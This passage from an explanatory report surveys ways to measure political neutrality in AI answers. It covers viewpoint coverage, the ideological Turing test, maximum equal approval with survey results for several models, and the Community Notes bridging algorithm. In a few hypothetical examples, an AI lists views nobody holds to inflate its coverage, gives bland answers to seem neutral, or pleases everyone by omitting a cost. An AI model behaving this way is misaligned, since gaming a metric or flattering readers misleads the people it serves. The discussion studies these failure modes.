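Researchers can also count how many views an answer includes. Political writers call the range of views a society treats as reasonable its *Overton window*. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a set of answers Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer to the question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

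Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a measure:

coverage = number of reasonable views the answer represents / number of reasonable views.

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a list of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, said whether they agreed with other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight AI models represented their perspective. The researchers then grouped people who had responded similarly to the statements and treated each group as holding one view. An answer counted as covering a view if that group's average rating of it was at least 4.

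On gun control, they found six views. Suppose an answer represents only two of them, the view that laws should be stricter, which 61 percent of participants held, and a mixed position, which 5 percent held. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. If each view is weighted by the share of people who hold it, the answer scores 0.66. The weighted version resembles Wikipedia's due weight, except that it counts people instead of reliable sources. On global warming, counting people would give sceptics a very different amount of space than counting sources would.

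The models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted measure. Coverage reached only 0.69 even when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it. Part of the shortfall may come from the measure, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

On the 15 questions that Westwood and his colleagues also used, the models that readers thought less slanted tended to cover fewer views. The correlation was −0.41, but with only seven models, one that strong could easily arise by chance. It is still plausible, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, that a model can look neutral by giving one bland, centrist answer that leaves out most people's views.

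An AI could get full coverage by listing every position it can think of, including some that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with *validity*, the share of the answer's views that people support. If an AI lists twelve views on gun control, including all six that people support, its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0.5. *DOCKET* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for AI-written comments on proposed American regulations, comparing them with comments people had filed.

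### Passing for a believer

An AI can include a view and still state it badly. In 2011 the economist Paul Krugman said that liberals could explain what conservatives think but conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, disagreed and proposed a way to settle the matter on Econlib (2011), which he called an *ideological Turing test*. (In the original Turing test, a computer tries to pass for a human.)

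Caplan would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on which one wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and libertarian readers would judge. Whoever fooled more voters would win. If the voters couldn't tell, about one in six would pick the impostor by chance.

An examiner could mix an AI's case against legal abortion with five cases written by opponents of legal abortion, and ask other opponents to pick out the AI's. She could then repeat the test with supporters, using cases for legal abortion. This is the opposite of what the undetectability standard requires, because the AI has to write so much like the side the user asks for that people on that side think one of them wrote it.

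The test is also better than having an AI model grade responses to paired prompts, because opponents of abortion would notice if an argument against it left out what they care about most, and the grader might not. But opponents might also pick out the AI because it wrote too fluently or avoided a false claim that real opponents often make. An examiner who wants to know whether the AI understands a view should therefore also ask people who hold it which statement makes the case best.

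Caplan calls the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom", though not a perfect one. People can have this ability and choose not to use it. A speechwriter who could pass as a member of either party may still write her best speeches for her own. Likewise, an AI might imitate a conservative flawlessly when an examiner asks it to, but summarize conservatives' arguments poorly the rest of the time.

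### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed having each side judge the ordinary answer instead. In February 2025 he defined a neutral answer as one that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. He calls this *maximum equal approval* and describes it as a way to put numbers on Wikipedia's policy. In May 2026 he and four colleagues published a formal version of the definition and a large test of it in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

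Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other possible answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The maximum equal approval answer, y\*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

y\* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, taken over all answers y on the frontier.

Suppose an AI could give three answers about gun control. The first gets an approval of 0.75 from opponents of stricter laws and 0.48 from supporters, the second gets 0.68 and 0.69, and the third gets 0.50 from both. The third gets equal approval, but both sides prefer the second, so the third is not on the frontier. The second is the maximum equal approval answer, with a gap of 0.01.

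If small changes in wording can shift approval smoothly from one side to the other, then in theory there is always an answer on the frontier that both sides approve of equally, because the frontier must cross the line of equal approval. It can cross only once. If two answers each had equal approval from both sides, both sides would prefer the higher-scoring one, so the other would not be on the frontier.

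The researchers chose approval because they think neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, as it does for a mediator in a conflict. They also want an answer to make the best case for each side, but the most persuasive case might be manipulative, and there is no agreed test for manipulation. So they rely on people from each side to mark an answer down if it presents their own case weakly or the other side's case misleadingly.

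### What people approved of

The researchers picked 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion, school vouchers and the death penalty. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. They collected 1,600 answers to these questions. Five AI models answered every question in their usual way, and GPT 5.4 wrote three more answers to each: one from each side's perspective and a "balanced" one, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

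The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue without knowing which model had written it. In the table, the "conservative side" means people who took the more conservative position on the issue, whatever they called themselves politically.

| Type of answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was the best equal-approval answer |
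|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |

The balanced answer scored well above the other types, and on every issue at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Each answer had only about 19 raters, so these results compare types of answer rather than individual answers. They also cover only eight types, and another type might have pleased both sides more.

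The gap in approval between the two sides was almost as small for Grok's usual answers as for the balanced ones, but Grok's were on the frontier for only one of the 20 issues. On the other 19, some other type of answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. An examiner who measured only the gap would have rated Grok about as highly as the balanced answer. Grok's answers also leaned in different directions on different issues, which its average doesn't show. The liberal side liked them more than the conservative side did on abortion and affirmative action, and the reverse was true on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

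Approval of answers that argued only a person's own side averaged about 0.75, roughly 0.06 higher than approval of balanced ones. On abortion, though, approval on the conservative side fell by 26 percent when the answer included the other side, and on moving money from the police to social services, approval on the liberal side fell by 14 percent. The researchers attribute these large drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin". But the paragraphs for each side may not have been equally good, and a weak case against abortion would also have lowered approval among abortion's opponents. An ideological Turing test on the two paragraphs could help to separate these explanations.

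Participants also rated whether each answer was "fair". On average, they rated balanced answers at most 2 percent lower than answers that argued only their own side, so they thought a one-sided answer in their favour was about as fair as a balanced one. This is why the method needs both sides' opinions of what is fair, rather than relying on one side's.

Many of the issues didn't follow the usual left–right divide. Participants' positions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative divide, and many people took liberal positions on some issues and conservative ones on others. If an AI defends unions, an observer who has to call it "liberal" or "conservative" has weaker evidence than she may think. Maximum equal approval avoids this problem by dividing people separately on each issue.

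### Support that remains after viewpoint

To use maximum equal approval, someone has to name the sides and find out who is on which. X's Community Notes system works out the sides from the ratings themselves. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, using the system's original name. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n, where 1 is helpful and 0 is unhelpful:

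r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful in general, and iᵤ reflects how lenient this user is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. X publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

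Suppose μ is 0.3, all users are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and users on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and those on the right +1. Ninety users on the left rate a note helpful and ten on the right rate it unhelpful. The equation fits these ratings exactly if the note's viewpoint fₙ is −0.5 and iₙ is 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. X doesn't publish the note, although 90 percent of its raters found it helpful. An earlier version of the system, which required 84 percent approval, would have accepted it. If 80 percent of the users on each side find a second note helpful, its fₙ is 0 and its iₙ is 0.5, so X publishes it.

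The real system estimates all these numbers together and penalises large values. The penalty on iₙ is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints, so the system counts support for a note as general helpfulness only where viewpoints can't easily explain it. Nobody defines "left" and "right" for the system. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, it learns whichever division best accounts for how people vote.

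This makes the method easy to apply to other conflicts. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that used the same equation to find statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could accept. Developers could use the equation to rank a chatbot's draft answers in a country whose parties they barely understand.

But the method doesn't produce equal approval. In Wojcik and colleagues' 2022 survey, nearly 80 percent of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful. This kind of method did narrow the gap in an earlier survey, where Democrats rated its notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans about 10 points more.

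The penalties also hold a note's score down until many people have rated it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had met every other main condition, and estimates that a third of them would reach a score of 0.40 if they received more ratings of the same quality. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still places everyone on a single line, which is a poor fit for issues like the death penalty. A chatbot can't wait for ratings before it answers, so a developer would need to train it on rated examples and hope that it learned what the examples had in common.

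### Approval and truth

People can approve of an answer because it flatters them or because they share its mistake. Maximum equal approval limits flattery of one side, since that will usually annoy the other, but it doesn't limit flattery that both sides enjoy. For example, an AI asked about public pensions could please everyone by not mentioning that somebody will have to pay more or receive less.

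Global warming is a harder case. If one side in a survey doesn't believe that humans are the main cause, an answer that plainly says they are will lose approval on that side. The answer with the highest equal approval might then present the cause as an open question, which is false balance. The researchers avoided this difficulty by asking about values, such as "do you favor carbon taxes?", rather than whether the climate is changing.

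They offer two replies. The first is that most controversial questions involve values as well as facts, and that disputes about facts are often disputes about which sources to trust. This is often true, but it doesn't help with a question that has a known answer, such as whether coal kills more people than nuclear power. The second, which they present as a conjecture for others to test, is that people will object to their opponents' misleading arguments, and that this should push answers towards accuracy.

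Community Notes gives some support to the conjecture. In one of the surveys, people who saw notes chosen by the equation were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the earlier 84 percent rule, the figure was 22 percent. So notes with support from both sides seem to have informed people better, as long as the posts really were misleading. But a note usually corrects one claim and can link to a source. It is much less clear that approval would favour the truth in a long answer about the economy, where few readers could spot an error.

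A developer can avoid relying on the conjecture by first discarding every draft that contains a false statement or a misleading omission, then choosing the remaining draft with the highest equal approval. Someone would still have to settle the facts, as under the accuracy-first standard. On global warming, the approval step could favour a respectful explanation of the evidence over a contemptuous one.

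Raters might also learn to exploit the method. Suppose a balanced answer gets 0.68 from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals, and a more conservative answer gets 0.74 and 0.64. If conservatives start rating every answer 0.10 lower, the balanced answer gets 0.58 and 0.69, while the conservative one gets 0.64 from both groups and becomes the one with equal approval. Conservatives would have moved the AI towards their side just by giving lower ratings. The participants in the study had no reason to do this, but supporters of a party would if they knew that their ratings would shape a popular chatbot.

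### Whose approval counts

Every method that represents views needs a rule for leaving some out. Wikipedia's editors can argue for weeks about whether a position is too marginal to mention, but a chatbot has to decide in seconds, on any question. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests using surveys to choose which views to include. If an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have its view represented. If the answer has four positions, a group needs 25 percent of the population. The mixed position on gun control, which 5 percent of Poole-Dayan's participants held, would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had at least 20 positions.

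This rule represents the views people hold, while Wikipedia's represents the views in published work, so this rule would include a popular mistake and leave out a sound argument that only a few specialists know. It also depends on whom the researchers survey. A sample of American voters would leave out most of the people mass deportation would affect directly.

Equal approval also gives members of a small group more influence than members of a large one. If 80 percent of people are on one side and 20 percent on the other, each person in the minority counts four times as much as each person in the majority. The researchers see this as a protection for minorities, who often have less power. A rule that divided space in proportion to each side's numbers would give the same minority a fifth of the answer. Neither rule is obviously right, and the better choice may depend on the question. A religious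 minority's view of a law that restricts its own worship deserves more than a fifth of the answer, but not every view held by a fifth of the population does.

A more radical objection is that treating unequal sides equally helps preserve the inequality between them. The researchers reply that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that an AI that openly favoured the weaker side would lose the other side's trust. They accept that equal approval is not always the right measure. They also think an AI should sometimes leave a position out, such as when its supporters are inciting imminent violence.

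### Guessing a side and judging treatment

Maximum equal approval and the undetectability standard both rely on observers who see the answer but not what influenced it, so these observers can miss a slanted choice of facts.

But under the undetectability standard, observers guess which side the AI is on, while under maximum equal approval they say whether it has treated their own side well. An AI that passes the first test by refusing to discuss abortion will probably do badly on the second, because people on both sides wanted an answer.

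An AI could also win equal approval from both sides even if everyone knows its politics. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* cites research on mediators in Central America which found that someone closely connected to one side of a conflict can sometimes mediate it effectively. The paper suggests that an AI openly aligned with one view might likewise earn broad trust.

An accurate answer about global warming can count against an AI under either standard. Under maximum equal approval, the AI can win back some of the conservatives it displeases by showing its evidence and taking their doubts seriously. A better explanation doesn't help under the undetectability standard, because observers can still take the conclusion as a clue to the AI's politics.
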